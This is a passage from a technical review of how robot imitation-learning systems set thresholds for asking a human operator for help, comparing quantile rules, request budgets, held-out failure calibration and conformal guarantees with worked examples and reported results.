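Firouzkouhi and colleagues report, without giving figures, that regularly recomputing the threshold as the policy improved largely removed the decline in requests. To see why, suppose further training halves all 20 scores from the gripper. With the threshold still at 0.049, only one score is above it, and the request rate falls from 10% to 5%. A recomputed threshold also halves, to 0.0245, so two scores are above it and the rate stays at 10%. Under the quantile rule, the robot keeps asking for help on the highest 10% of its scores, however good it becomes.

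ThriftyDAgger's results in the pushing task fit this explanation. It averaged between 1,280 and 1,308 labels whether it started with 1,000 expert states or 20,000. CRSAIL averaged between 398 and 761, and needed fewer with the three larger datasets than with the two smaller ones.

A constant request rate wastes requests once the robot rarely fails, but it can be useful during training. An operator who is available for 12 minutes an hour may be paid the same whether or not the robot asks for help, and any minutes it doesn't use produce no training data. Recomputing the threshold as the robot learns sends the operator the states that are still least familiar.

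A constant rate also keeps the operator from getting more requests when scores rise. If the gripper moves to a new table and all its scores double, five of the 20 are above the old threshold and the request rate rises to 25%. Recomputing the threshold keeps the rate at 10%, although the robot now probably needs more help.

A designer can combine the original threshold with the current quantile by using whichever is higher. The request rate then falls to 5% when the scores halve and stays at 10% when they double. After the doubling, the robot doesn't ask at three of the five steps whose scores exceed the original threshold. By counting such steps, the designer can tell when the budget has become too small.

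### A learned signal that falls as the agent improves

Cai and colleagues criticize ThriftyDAgger for continuing to ask about situations the agent has already mastered. Their method, AIM, trains a network to predict where the expert would step in. The target value is −1 for the expert's actions and +1 for agent actions that differ too much from the expert's. Training also passes high values back to the states that lead up to such actions, so that the agent can ask before it makes a mistake. As the agent comes to match the expert, the predicted values fall.

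They compared the methods with a limit of 2,000 expert-controlled steps and five training runs each.

| | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive: success rate | 60% | 58% | 82% |
| MetaDrive: steps under expert control | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| MiniGrid: success rate | 38% | 42% | 63% |
| MiniGrid: steps under expert control | 36% | 27% | 9% |

In MetaDrive, AIM had a higher success rate than ThriftyDAgger even though it needed slightly more help per step, probably because it asked in more useful places. On a simple test road, after 2,000 training steps, AIM asked only near the traffic cones and a roadblock, while ThriftyDAgger also asked on clear stretches. By 4,000 steps, AIM had stopped asking. The experts in all these tests were neural networks, which never tire or make the mistakes a person would.

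AIM also recomputes its threshold as a quantile, with a target of 5%. It computes the quantile over all the states the agent has controlled since the start of training, including early ones where it did badly, which probably explains how the request rate can fall. If the quantile covered only the agent's latest states, 5% of them would always exceed it and the requests could never stop. A designer who recomputes a quantile therefore has to decide how far back the recorded scores should go, because a longer history lets the request rate decline instead of holding it steady.

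### Budgets that can run out

A designer may have a fixed total number of requests instead of a rate. Researchers in reinforcement learning study this problem as action advising, in which a student agent can ask a trained teacher for the right action a limited number of times. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021), in *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation*, gave their students 25,000 requests for 5 million steps of an Atari game. The simplest strategy, early advising, asks at every step until none are left, so it uses all its requests in the first 0.5% of training.

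Their own method, AIR, trains a second network to imitate the teacher and asks for advice only when that network is uncertain. After each round of training, AIR automatically sets its threshold to the 90th percentile of the network's uncertainty in the stored states where the network correctly reproduces the teacher's advice. Because this percentile comes from states the teacher has already advised on, rather than the states the student is visiting now, it is not a target request rate. The student asks less often as it meets fewer unfamiliar states.

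The imitation network also lets the student reuse old advice. Comparing AIR with a version that reuses advice in the same way but collects it by early advising isolates the effect of when the student asks. The table shows average final scores over three runs.

| Game | Early advising | Asking when uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,102 | 1,184 |
| Freeway | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| Pong | 11.2 | 11.8 |
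| Q*bert | 3,764 | 3,814 |
| Seaquest | 8,083 | 8,614 |

Asking when uncertain did slightly better in four games, but most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. İlhan and colleagues also compared the automatic threshold for deciding when to reuse advice with one set by hand. The scores were similar, but setting the threshold by hand required trial access to the games.

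AIR uses most of its budget early, because the imitation network is uncertain about almost everything at first. *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sahir, Das and colleagues, 2022) tried to spread the requests out by using the student's own uncertainty. The student asks when its uncertainty is above the 70th percentile of up to 10,000 recent values. Over five games with ten runs each, the version that also reused advice scored about the same as AIR. The version without reuse did about as well as early advising in most games.

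A threshold at the 70th percentile also uses up a small budget too early. If the student asks at 30% of steps, 25,000 requests last about 83,000 steps. Making them last 5 million steps would require a threshold at the 99.5th percentile. Sahir and colleagues suggest starting near the 50th percentile and moving toward the 100th during training, but they didn't test this. The budget can still run out early if the schedule doesn't account for how many requests are left.

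A pacing rule can take the remaining budget into account by recomputing the target as

$$\alpha_t=\frac{\text{requests left}}{\text{robot-controlled steps left}}$$

The operator who can answer 12 one-minute requests an hour can answer 96 in an eight-hour shift, which allows a request rate of 0.42%. If the robot has used 60 of them after four hours, 36 remain, or nine an hour for the rest of the shift. The robot then controls 51 minutes of each hour, or 3,060 steps, so the target rate falls to 0.29% and the threshold moves from the 0.9958 quantile to the 0.9971 quantile. Without this correction, the robot would probably run out of requests about an hour before the shift ends.

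Near the end of a quiet shift, the same formula would lower the threshold until the robot was asking about ordinary steps just to use up its requests, so the threshold needs a lower limit, such as the point where a request takes as much time as it saves. Spreading requests evenly makes sense in operation, where a failure in the afternoon is as bad as one in the morning. In training, early advice influences everything the agent learns afterward, so using more of the requests at the start can be reasonable.

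### The same request rate with more failures

The quantile rule can keep the number of requests close to a target, but it does not limit the number of missed failures. In the earlier example of 1,000 episodes, a robot limited to 100 requests caught 27 of 50 failures. The following table varies the number of episodes that would fail, with the request rate fixed at 10% and the two score distributions unchanged.

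| Episodes that would fail | Threshold for 100 requests | Failures caught | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.31 | 6 | 4 |
| 50 | 1.42 | 27 | 23 |
| 200 | 1.84 | 73 | 127 |

An operator who saw only the number of requests could not tell these robots apart. The threshold rises as failures become more common, because there are more high scores but still only 100 requests. If missed failures are much worse than wasted requests, the designer needs the threshold to fall instead.

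Training can also fail to correct mistakes on which the ensemble agrees. Haridas and colleagues sometimes saw their networks agree confidently on a wrong action. The expert then received no question about that state, so the next policy made the same mistake, and the cycle could repeat. When they started training without demonstrations, 30 of 50 rounds ended in similar failures, which they suspect had this cause. A designer can find such cases only by checking how the robot's episodes end.

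## Calibrating the threshold on held-out failures

To limit missed failures, a designer needs recordings of the robot failing. She lets the robot run without help and notes which episodes fail and the last moment a person could have saved each one. She then finds the highest disagreement score each episode reached before that moment. She chooses a threshold using some of the episodes and measures its miss rate and false alarm rate on the others. The policy must not have been trained on any of these episodes.

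### Running the robot without help

The runs should be done where a failure does little harm, such as in a simulator or on a fenced-off table with soft objects. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) recorded 200 unaided episodes for each of four simulated manipulation tasks, twice as many as Lee and colleagues. Both groups used policies that failed often, since a policy that succeeds 99% of the time would fail only once or twice in that many episodes.

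The failures of a half-trained policy may differ from those of the deployed policy. A half-trained policy probably fails mostly where it has seen few demonstrations, and where disagreement tends to be high. More training removes many of these failures, so a larger share of the remaining ones occur in bottleneck states, where disagreement is low. A miss rate measured on the half-trained policy then underestimates the miss rate of the deployed one.

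### Finding the last moment when help would work

An episode's outcome doesn't show when the failure began. *FailureSpot* (2026) gives two examples in which a detector trained on whole-episode labels placed the start of a failure too early or too late. So the designer also needs to label the point at which recovery became impossible.

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) found a way to label irreversible states with few questions. Their agents learn by trial and error and sometimes reach such states, for example by pushing an object off a table. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a binary search can find where the irreversible states begin. In a 175-step recording, the designer first asks whether a person could still have saved the episode at step 88. If so, she searches the later half, and otherwise the earlier half. She needs at most eight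 questions, compared with 175 if she judged every step.

The search can go wrong when recovery becomes possible again. A part that rolls out of reach may roll back, or a robot with its arm in an awkward position may be more likely to recover a few seconds later. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in simulation by saving the complete state of the robot and its policy every eight or ten steps, restoring each state several times, and counting how often the robot still finished in the time left. A state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of its success rate was at least one half, so two successes in four replays were too few. In one failed run, the last recoverable checkpoint was step 48.

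Whether a failure is recoverable depends on who or what responds to it. Of 66 failures of one policy under altered conditions, only 14 had a recoverable checkpoint if the robot carried on. The number rose to 34 with the addition of a scripted manoeuvre in which the robot paused, sometimes let go of the object, and backed away. No threshold could have made either response reliable in the other 32 cases, though a skilled person might have saved some of them. Designers should therefore label each failure according to what their own operators can do.

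On their real robots, Li and colleagues used a quicker method, in which a person judged only whether the episode was still recoverable when the alarm went off. This takes one judgement per alarm, but changing the threshold moves the alarm and requires a new judgement, whereas a labelled deadline can be reused for every threshold.

### Scoring failures before the deadline

The robot must ask for help early enough to leave time to respond before the failure becomes unrecoverable. If the robot can pause safely, the response time is only the delay before it stops. This can still be several seconds if a large vision-language model does the monitoring. In *Recova* (2026), the median delay for a verdict on whether to intervene was 4.5 seconds. If the robot can't pause, the response time also includes the time until the operator takes control.

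Suppose the robot takes one step per second and a person takes five seconds to respond. For each failed episode, the designer records the highest disagreement score reached at least five steps before recovery became impossible, because help requested later would arrive too late. For each successful episode, she records the highest score at any step, because any request would be wasted.

| Failure | Recovery impossible from step | Highest score in the whole episode | Highest score before the deadline |
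|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 0.164 | 0.071 |
| B | 48 | 0.120 | 0.090 |
| C | 103 | 0.210 | 0.018 |
| D | 35 | 0.088 | 0.062 |
| E | 80 | 0.036 | 0.012 |

A threshold of 0.085 seems to catch four of the five failures, but only B's request comes in time. At 0.06, three requests come in time. C's score rises only after the robot has dropped the part, so catching it in time would require a threshold below 0.018.

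Lee and colleagues counted a request at any point in a failing episode as correct, so their figures may include requests that came too late. In one charger-plugging episode, Diff-DAgger asked for help at 9.1 seconds, when the charger slipped. In another, ThriftyDAgger asked at 14.7 seconds, after the robot had dropped the charger, and that request would count as correct too.

An early request for help is useful only if the help improves the outcome. *Body and Soul* (2026) cites a study that predicted a robot policy's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably improved the policy's success rate.

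### Choosing on one part and testing on another

The designer should split the recordings into two parts by episode, because neighbouring steps aren't independent. If the first part contains 30 failures and she accepts a miss rate of 10%, she can miss three, so she sets the threshold just below the fourth-lowest failure score. She then tests it once on the second part. If she adjusts the threshold after seeing the result, she needs new episodes to test it.

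The designer could instead limit false alarms, for example to 5% of successful episodes, but even that may be too high. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the limit for a robot that responds to every alarm by stopping and starting again. Stopping a failing run early saves only the rest of that run, while a false alarm throws away a run that would have succeeded. Even a detector that recognized every failure immediately would be worth using only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful episodes. With a simple monitor tuned for 5%, completing a task used more resources than it did with no intervention. The limit would be different if an operator could rescue an episode without restarting it, so the designer should calculate it from the losses and savings in her own system.

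### What a log of requests leaves out

Unaided runs take time, so a designer may prefer to use the log of a robot that is already working. But if a person took over during an episode, the log can't show whether the robot would have succeeded alone. The log may also lack outcomes for episodes in which the robot didn't ask for help, for example because nobody noticed a misplaced part.

Suppose the robot in the 1,000-episode example uses a threshold of 1.42, and the designer wants a new one that catches 90% of failures. Her choice depends on which outcomes she knows.

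| Known outcomes | Threshold fitted to catch 90% | Failures it really catches | Requests per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 0.22 | 90% | 438 |
| Only episodes with a request | 1.55 | 48% | 81 |
| Only episodes without a request | −0.18 | 95% | 589 |

The second row applies if operators judge the robot's plan before taking over but nobody checks the other episodes. All 27 known failures score above 1.42, so a threshold of 1.55 appears to catch 90% of them. Refitting the threshold to each new log makes the problem worse. After five rounds, the robot would catch only 31% of failures, even though the catch rate estimated from each log would be 90%.

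The third row applies if failures are obvious except when a person takes over. The 23 known failures all have scores below 1.42, so the fitted threshold is too low and the robot asks too often. Counting every takeover as a caught failure doesn't solve this. That would give 100 caught failures and 23 missed ones, or 81% caught, when the true rate is 53%.

Random audits can supply the missing outcomes. Suppose a person checks a random 10% of the 900 episodes without a request. In these 90 episodes, they would find about two of the 23 missed failures, and each failure found would count as ten in the estimate. The estimate is right on average but very rough, because finding one failure would give a total of 10 and finding four would give 40.

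Auditing more often just below the threshold is more efficient. About 338 episodes have scores between 0.22 and 1.42, and they include 18 of the missed failures. Ninety audits there would find about five, each representing 3.75 missed failures. The designer still needs some audits at lower scores, where the other five missed failures are. To learn about takeovers, she can have the operator let the robot continue after some randomly chosen requests, if a failure would do little harm.

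### Using the moments when people step in

Kelly and colleagues set HG-DAgger's threshold by averaging the disagreement scores at a human driver's later interventions, which effectively treats each intervention as a failure about to happen. The driver watches continuously, so no episode goes unchecked.

Their results suggest that these scores are useful. On 40 random arrangements of parked cars, they tested whether the threshold separated free road from places that were off the road or occupied by a car. The threshold was close to the best possible on every measure they tried. In simulation, cars that started in states above the threshold left the road 20 times as often per metre as those that started below it.

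The method relies on the driver recognizing danger promptly. Suppose the disagreement score doubles every second as a car drifts towards an obstacle. If the driver takes two seconds to react, the logged score will be four times what it was when the danger became visible, and the threshold will be far too high. Kelly and colleagues warn against using HG-DAgger where a person can't quickly recognize unsafe situations and react to them. A nervous driver who steps in while disagreement is still low will make the threshold too low.

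The driver may also react to things the policy can't detect. The driver could see the whole scene, while the policy received only the car's position, heading and speed, and its distances to the lane edges and nearest obstacles. Interventions for reasons like these can have low disagreement scores, which pull the average down and lead to unnecessary requests for help.

Even with a perfect driver, setting the threshold at the average intervention score is a poor way to limit missed failures. The failing episodes in the 1,000-episode example have an average score of 1.5, and a threshold there would catch only half of them. To catch 90%, a designer should use the 10th percentile of the intervention scores instead. She can estimate wasted requests from the scores at moments when the driver did not intervene, as long as the driver intervened whenever necessary. But interventions become rare as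 the policy improves, so the most relevant part of the log may contain few entries.

### How ASkDAgger estimates missing outcomes

*ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) collects the missing judgements during training. When the robot asks for help, it displays its planned action, such as where it will grasp a bolt and where it will insert it. The person either approves the plan, or rejects it and demonstrates a better one. Either response shows whether the robot would have succeeded, but the robot receives no judgement on plans it didn't ask about.

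The user can choose a target sensitivity, the share of failures that lead to a request for help (one minus the miss rate). ASkDAgger then recomputes the threshold as follows.

1. It takes a window of recent cases that is long enough to include a minimum number of known failures (15 in the robot experiments).
2. It fits a straight line to the uncertainty scores over successive policy updates and uses the slope to adjust old scores. If scores fall by 0.002 per update, a score of 0.60 from 50 updates ago becomes 0.50.
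3. It fits a logistic curve, $p(u)=1/(1+e^{-(wu+b)})$, which gives the probability of failure at each score $u$.
4. For each case without a judgement, it draws a label at random from this curve. A case with a failure probability of 0.1 counts as a failure in about one draw out of ten.
5. It finds the threshold that reaches the target on the real and imputed labels together. It repeats the draws several times and uses the median threshold.

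Separately from the threshold, the robot asks about a random share of all cases. These random queries provide judgements at low scores, where the curve would otherwise rely on extrapolation. They also catch some failures, so the threshold has to catch fewer. If $\sigma$ is the threshold's own sensitivity and $r$ the share of random queries, the total sensitivity is

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}=\sigma+r(1-\sigma)$$

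For a target of 0.9 with 20% random queries, the threshold needs a sensitivity of $(0.9-0.2)/(1-0.2)=0.875$. Out of 1,000 failures, the threshold catches 875, and the random queries catch 25 of the remaining 125.

The logistic curve is exactly right for the 1,000-episode example, where both groups of scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. It fits less well if many failures occur in bottleneck states with low scores. Even if the random queries find some of these failures, a logistic curve cannot fall and then rise again as the score increases.

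Luijkx and colleagues tested the procedure on MNIST, which contains 60,000 images of handwritten digits. A network classified 128 images at a time and retrained after every five batches. It asked for the correct label when its uncertainty exceeded the threshold, and also at random in 10% of cases. They ran the experiment ten times for each of nine target sensitivities from 0.1 to 0.9, and the average sensitivity was within 0.007 of every target. Leaving out parts of the procedure gave the following results.

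| Target sensitivity | Full procedure | Without imputed labels | Without trend correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.304 | 0.171 | 0.272 |
| 0.5 | 0.497 | 0.236 | 0.448 |
| 0.7 | 0.695 | 0.350 | 0.655 |
| 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.628 | 0.880 |

Without imputed labels, the network missed 37% of its errors instead of the intended 10%. The second row of the earlier table shows the same bias, and 10% random queries were too few to remove it. The trend correction mattered mostly early in training, when uncertainty fell quickly.

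Random queries increase the number of wasted requests. At a target sensitivity of 0.9, the reported results imply a false alarm rate of about 44% with 5% random queries and 50% with 20%. The total sensitivity also can't be lower than the share of random queries, so with a target of 0.1 and 20% random queries, the measured sensitivity was 0.2.

The robot experiments used CLIPort, a system that uses a camera image and a written command to choose where to pick up and place objects. Luijkx and colleagues trained ten policies on each of four simulated tasks, with a target sensitivity of 0.9 and 20% random queries. They report that the procedure held the target on all four tasks, but they calculated sensitivity over the latest 50 failures, so chance alone gives each estimate a standard deviation of about four percentage points. The procedure also held its target while a real robot arm learned to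 insert bolts into a model engine.

ASkDAgger needed fewer human demonstrations than ThriftyDAgger and SafeDAgger, but this doesn't show that its threshold was better. It also reused approved plans and relabelled some failed ones as successes at a different task. A version with the same threshold procedure but without this reuse needed far more demonstrations.

The approach works best for robots that make a few large decisions. In the engine task, approving a plan took 3.7 seconds on average, and executing it took about 25 seconds. A person can't judge 20 actions a second, so a robot that asks about individual movements needs labels for longer stretches of behaviour.

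### Reward-DAgger's search for a fixed setting

Li and colleagues replace disagreement with an estimate of how much of the task the robot has completed. A general-purpose model computes this estimate from camera images and the written instruction. The robot asks for help if the estimate drops sharply over a short period or stops rising over a longer one. This rule has five settings: the lengths of the two periods, a trend threshold for each, and the minimum size of a drop.

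They tested 3,600 combinations of these settings. For each task, they set aside 50 of the 200 unaided runs for training competing methods and used the other 150 for evaluation. They capped the share of successful runs that could trigger a false alarm, then chose the combination that detected failures earliest within the cap. To avoid choosing and testing on the same runs, they used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the runs into five groups, chose the settings on four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on each group once. They repeated the procedure with five random divisions and varied the cap to show how accuracy trades off against detection time.

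The next table shows the average time to detect a failure at each minimum accuracy. Accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Undetected failures count as 40 seconds, the time limit.

| Task | At least 80% accuracy | At least 90% accuracy | At least 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4 s | 9.0 s | 15.6 s |
| 1 | 8.0 s | 10.4 s | 12.1 s |
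| 4 | 8.2 s | 11.2 s | 15.1 s |
| 6 | 8.6 s | 13.9 s | 17.9 s |

Raising the accuracy from 80% to 95% delayed detection by 4 to 9 seconds. Reward-DAgger reached an accuracy of at least 96% on every task, higher than ThriftyDAgger, Diff-DAgger and three other methods. But Li and colleagues didn't label the last recoverable moment in these runs, so the table doesn't show which alarms came early enough.

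They argue that scores computed from a policy need recalibration whenever the policy changes, while a progress estimate can keep the same settings. Disagreement scores clearly have this weakness, since retraining can change all of them at once. In the simulated experiments, they recorded 50 new runs after every update for each of three competing methods. They left these methods out of the real-robot experiments because calibration was very unstable with only 20 runs.

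Recalibration requires new failures only when the threshold has to meet a target miss rate. Lee and colleagues reset their threshold after every update by computing a quantile of scores on the training data, which requires no new failures but does take computing time. Setting the ensemble's threshold took 48 times as long as setting Diff-DAgger's.

A progress threshold can also become outdated. If retraining makes the robot slower but more careful, its progress may level off more often in successful runs and trigger more false alarms. For later rounds of training, Li and colleagues report success rates and the return on human effort, but not how accurately the fixed settings detected failures. On four real tasks with 20 trials each, the final policies averaged 64% success with Reward-DAgger, 55% with Diff-DAgger and 53% with ThriftyDAgger. These differences could be due to chance.

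Keeping the settings fixed also reduces lead time. In simulation, the rule for stalled progress needs more than 11 seconds of images to trigger a request. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method reacts to signs of failure instead of anticipating them, which makes it less suitable where failures are dangerous or hard to undo. Disagreement can rise before anything has gone wrong, so recalibrating may be worthwhile in those cases.

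### When there are too few failures

The miss rate is very uncertain when there are few failures. The following table gives its 95% confidence interval from Wilson's formula, assuming that a previously chosen threshold misses 10% of the failures in the test part.

| Failures in the test part | Missed | 95% interval for the miss rate | Episodes needed if 5% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2% to 40% | 200 |
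| 50 | 5 | 4% to 21% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 30 | 7% to 14% | 6,000 |

Catching all ten failures in a test would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. The numbers in the table don't include the failures needed to choose the threshold. A designer can use the same failures to choose the threshold and test it with cross-validation, or with a conformal procedure if she wants a finite-sample guarantee.

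Simulation produces failures quickly, and on a real robot the designer can induce them by moving an object, changing the lighting or loosening the gripper. But induced failures can be easier to detect than natural ones. If induced failures in the 1,000-episode example had an average score of 2.5 and natural failures an average of 1.5, a threshold of 1.22 would catch 90% of the induced failures but only 61% of the natural ones. The designer should therefore reserve any natural failures she has for the test.

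She should also induce several kinds of failure. In *Body and Soul*, the robot chose the wrong target in 24% of its failures and lost track of the order of steps or its progress in another 19%. *RESETTLE* (2026) found that high disagreement was more common in failed runs than in successful ones when objects or the robot started in unusual positions. But mistakes about location or the instruction sometimes triggered no alarm because the policy's proposals were consistent with each other. If she induced failures only by moving objects, she would overestimate how well disagreement detects failures.

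With few failures, trying many thresholds or settings makes it likely that one will look good by chance. Suppose each of the 3,600 combinations really caught 80% of failures and their results were independent. With 20 failures, about 41 combinations would catch all 20 by luck. With 100 failures, almost certainly none would catch them all. Real combinations give similar results, so the effect is smaller, but Li and colleagues suspect it explains why settings chosen on one task lost between 1.6 and 7.7 percentage points of accuracy on other tasks, depending on how much accuracy the researchers were willing to give up for speed. Settings chosen on three tasks together lost almost nothing on average when applied to the fourth.

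Despite that average, some settings did not transfer well to new tasks. One combination chosen on three tasks was 11 points less accurate on another task than settings chosen for that task. A designer who uses a threshold from other tasks therefore still needs some failures from her own task to test it.

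## Conformal thresholds and what they guarantee

Testing a threshold on 50 or fewer held-out failures gives only a rough estimate of its miss rate. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, can use the same failures to set a threshold that keeps the average miss rate at or below a chosen limit, such as 10%, whatever distribution the scores follow. The designer only has to sort the recorded scores and pick the one at a given rank, but the guarantee is weaker than it first appears.

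### Counting places

The five failures had highest scores before the deadline of 0.012, 0.018, 0.062, 0.071 and 0.090. If a sixth failure comes from the same process, its highest score is equally likely to hold any rank among the six. A robot that asks for help whenever its score is at or above 0.012 will miss the sixth failure only if that failure ranks lowest, which has a chance of 1/6, or 16.7%. With the threshold at 0.018, the chance of a miss is 2/6.

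With 50 recorded failures, a new one can take any of 51 places. If the robot asks at or above the fifth-lowest recorded score, it misses the new failure only when that failure takes one of the five places below. The chance is 5/51, or 9.8%, which meets a 10% target. For $n$ failures and a target of $\epsilon$, the designer uses the score in place $k$, counting from the lowest:

$$k=\lfloor \epsilon\,(n+1)\rfloor,\qquad \Pr(\text{miss})=\frac{k}{n+1}\le\epsilon$$

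Tied scores can only lower the chance of a miss, because the robot also asks when a score equals the threshold.

The extra place matters when there are few failures. A designer with 30 failures who accepts three misses might set the threshold just below the fourth-lowest score. The chance of missing a new failure would then be 4/31, or 12.9%. Setting the threshold just below the third-lowest score reduces that chance to 3/31, or 9.7%.

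Since $k$ has to be at least one, the smallest miss rate the designer can enforce this way is $1/(n+1)$.

| Target miss rate | Failures needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 2% | 49 |
| 1% | 99 |

With exactly the minimum number of recorded failures, the threshold is the lowest score among them, so one unusual failure can make the robot ask for help almost all the time. Luo and colleagues found that about one and a half times the minimum was enough in practice, which is about 30 failures for a 5% target.

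They also proved that with fewer than the minimum number of failures, any rule that uses only the order of the scores must have a false alarm rate of at least $1-(n+1)\epsilon$, where $n$ is the number of failures and $\epsilon$ is the target. With 50 failures and a 1% target, that is 49%. A designer could meet the target by using the lowest failure score as the threshold in 51% of episodes and calling a person regardless of the score in the other 49%, but few operators would accept that.

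The guarantee holds even when the score is poor, but a poor score leads to more false alarms. In the 1,000-episode example, a conformal threshold for a 10% miss rate would usually be near 0.22, and at that threshold the robot would make about 438 requests.

### What exchangeability requires

The rank argument relies on the recorded failures and the new one being exchangeable. In practice, they should all come from the same policy doing the same tasks, and the designer should define the deadline the same way for each. She also shouldn't use the recorded failures to choose the score. If she tried ten scores on 50 failures and kept the one that rated those failures highest, a new failure would tend to rank lower than the recorded ones. Changes to the robot or its surroundings during operation can also break exchangeability.

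The guarantee still holds if the share of episodes that fail differs between calibration and operation. Luo and colleagues point out that the threshold depends only on the failures, and they confirmed this by deleting safe examples from their calibration data. A designer can therefore collect failures faster than they would normally occur, as long as the kinds of failure and their proportions match those in operation.

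The guarantee doesn't require future failures to be independent of each other. Luo and colleagues give the example of calibrating on short pieces of many different drives and testing on several pieces of one new drive. Each new piece is exchangeable with the calibration data, even though the new pieces resemble one another. But the limit applies to each failure separately, so misses may cluster. If a company has ten warehouses and failures within a warehouse are all alike, a 10% limit could still be met if the robots caught every failure in nine warehouses and none in the tenth. Luo and colleagues therefore consider the guarantee more reassuring for a single driver, who will rarely meet more than one dangerous situation, than for the owner of a large fleet.

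### Limiting misses in cars and quadcopters

Luo and colleagues applied the method to a system that warns drivers when another road user is about to come too close. An existing program predicted where nearby road users would go. The score was the predicted distance to the nearest one, adjusted so that road users in the car's path counted as closer than those to the side. The calibration data came from two public collections of recorded drives, with roughly 50 to 70 dangerous cases from one and about 50 from the other.

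Over 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the theoretical limit and was usually within one or two percentage points of the target. On the nuScenes driving data, the false alarm rate was well below 1%. The driving score evidently separated dangerous cases from safe ones better than the grasping score, which produced false alarms on 4% to 11% of successful grasps. The recorded drivers never received the warnings, so the experiment measured detection but not whether drivers would have reacted in time.

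In these tests, a formula or a recorded outcome determined which cases were failures. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person decides instead, by watching simulated quadcopter flights and stopping any that look unsafe. The score compares the current state with the nearest state at which the person stopped an earlier flight and with the nearest state from a safe flight. A low score means danger, so the ranks run in the opposite direction.

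Conformal methods usually need to set the threshold using failures that were not used to build the score. Feldman and colleagues proved that, with their score, every failure can be used for both. The designer calculates each recorded failure's score as if it were new, using only the other failures and the safe states. She then sorts these scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$. With 25 failures ($n$) and a target miss rate of 20% ($\epsilon$), that is the 21st-lowest score. If no scores tie, the average miss rate is then between about 12% and 20%.

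In their first experiment, the quadcopter flew towards a goal with no information about the obstacles in the room and collided in 52% of flights. They calibrated the warning system on 25 unsafe flights and some safe ones, repeated this 20 times with new data, and tested on 500 flights. The share of all flights that collided without a warning stayed below the target miss rate times the collision rate, as the theory predicts. For a 20% target, that limit is 0.20 × 0.52, or 10.4% of flights.

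The second experiment used a policy that steers through a gate from camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45. With 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights for calibration, the average miss rate was below the target for every method of compressing the images. Two forms of principal component analysis gave fewer false alarms than a neural network trained on the safe flights and than CLIP, a large pretrained image model.

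The guarantee is only that a warning comes no later than the moment the person would have stopped the flight. If the operator needs time to respond, the person has to stop flights early, or the designer has to mark a state several steps before the stop.

A warning may also fail to prevent the collision. Feldman and colleagues tested a backup controller that steered towards a recorded safe flight when its predicted path entered a flagged region. With a 10% target, 7 of 50 flights (14%) collided, although the guarantee allows collisions without a warning in only 5.2% of flights. The backup controller probably failed to use some of the warnings, though with only 50 flights the difference could be due to chance. In larger tests, the collision rate was close to the limit.

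When they instead made the planner avoid the flagged regions from the start, it collided in 32% of flights, often at the corners of obstacles. The constraint had moved the failures to places where few had occurred before, so the new failures were not exchangeable with the recorded ones. A takeover avoids this problem up to the first request, because the robot's behavior doesn't change until then. Once the person hands control back, the robot may be in states that unaided runs would not have reached, so the guarantee may not cover later requests in the same episode.

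### Limiting false alarms instead

A designer without recorded failures can apply the rank argument to successes. With 50 successful episodes, she takes the highest score from each and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. If the robot asks for help only when its score exceeds the 46th, a new successful episode triggers a request only if its highest score ranks in the top five of the 51. The false alarm rate is again 5/51 on average.

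This limit doesn't restrict misses. In the 1,000-episode example, a 10% false alarm rate corresponds to a threshold of about 1.28, at which the robot catches 59% of failures. If the failures' mean score were 0.4 instead of 1.5, the robot would catch 19% with the same guarantee. A mean of 0.4 is about the separation that Lee and colleagues' results implied for an ensemble in cube stacking.

A limit on false alarms helps control the operator's workload. If 5% of episodes would fail and at most 10% of the others trigger a request, the robot asks for help in no more than 14.5% of episodes on average. If 20% would fail, the upper limit is 28%. A designer using this method should therefore treat it as a way to keep requests within a limit, and measure the miss rate separately as soon as she has data from failed episodes.

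### Why the limit has to cover a whole episode

A robot checks its score at every step, so a limit on the false-alarm rate per step doesn't determine how many episodes will have a false alarm. A 1% rate per step can mean a false alarm in most 175-step episodes, or in far fewer if high scores tend to occur in consecutive steps.

Counting every step as a separate case also breaks the rank argument. Suppose a designer records ten successful episodes of 100 steps each, and the score hardly changes within an episode. She sets the threshold at the 991st lowest of the 1,000 scores, expecting false alarms on at most 1% of steps. But that score belongs to the episode with the highest scores. A new successful episode has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all ten, and then nearly every step exceeds the threshold. The real false alarm rate is about 9%, because the 1,000 scores represent only ten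 separate cases.

The designer avoids this mistake by ranking one score per episode, as she did with the held-out failures. Feldman and colleagues used only the state in which the person stopped the flight, its final state. A flight with no warning at any step also has none in its final state, so the miss rate for whole flights can't exceed the miss rate for final states.

A constant threshold has to be high enough for the most uncertain stage of the task. If disagreement scores in successful runs often reach 0.09 while the robot grasps a part, the threshold will be at least that high, and a score of 0.05 during a simple approach won't trigger a request for help even if it is five times the normal value for that stage.

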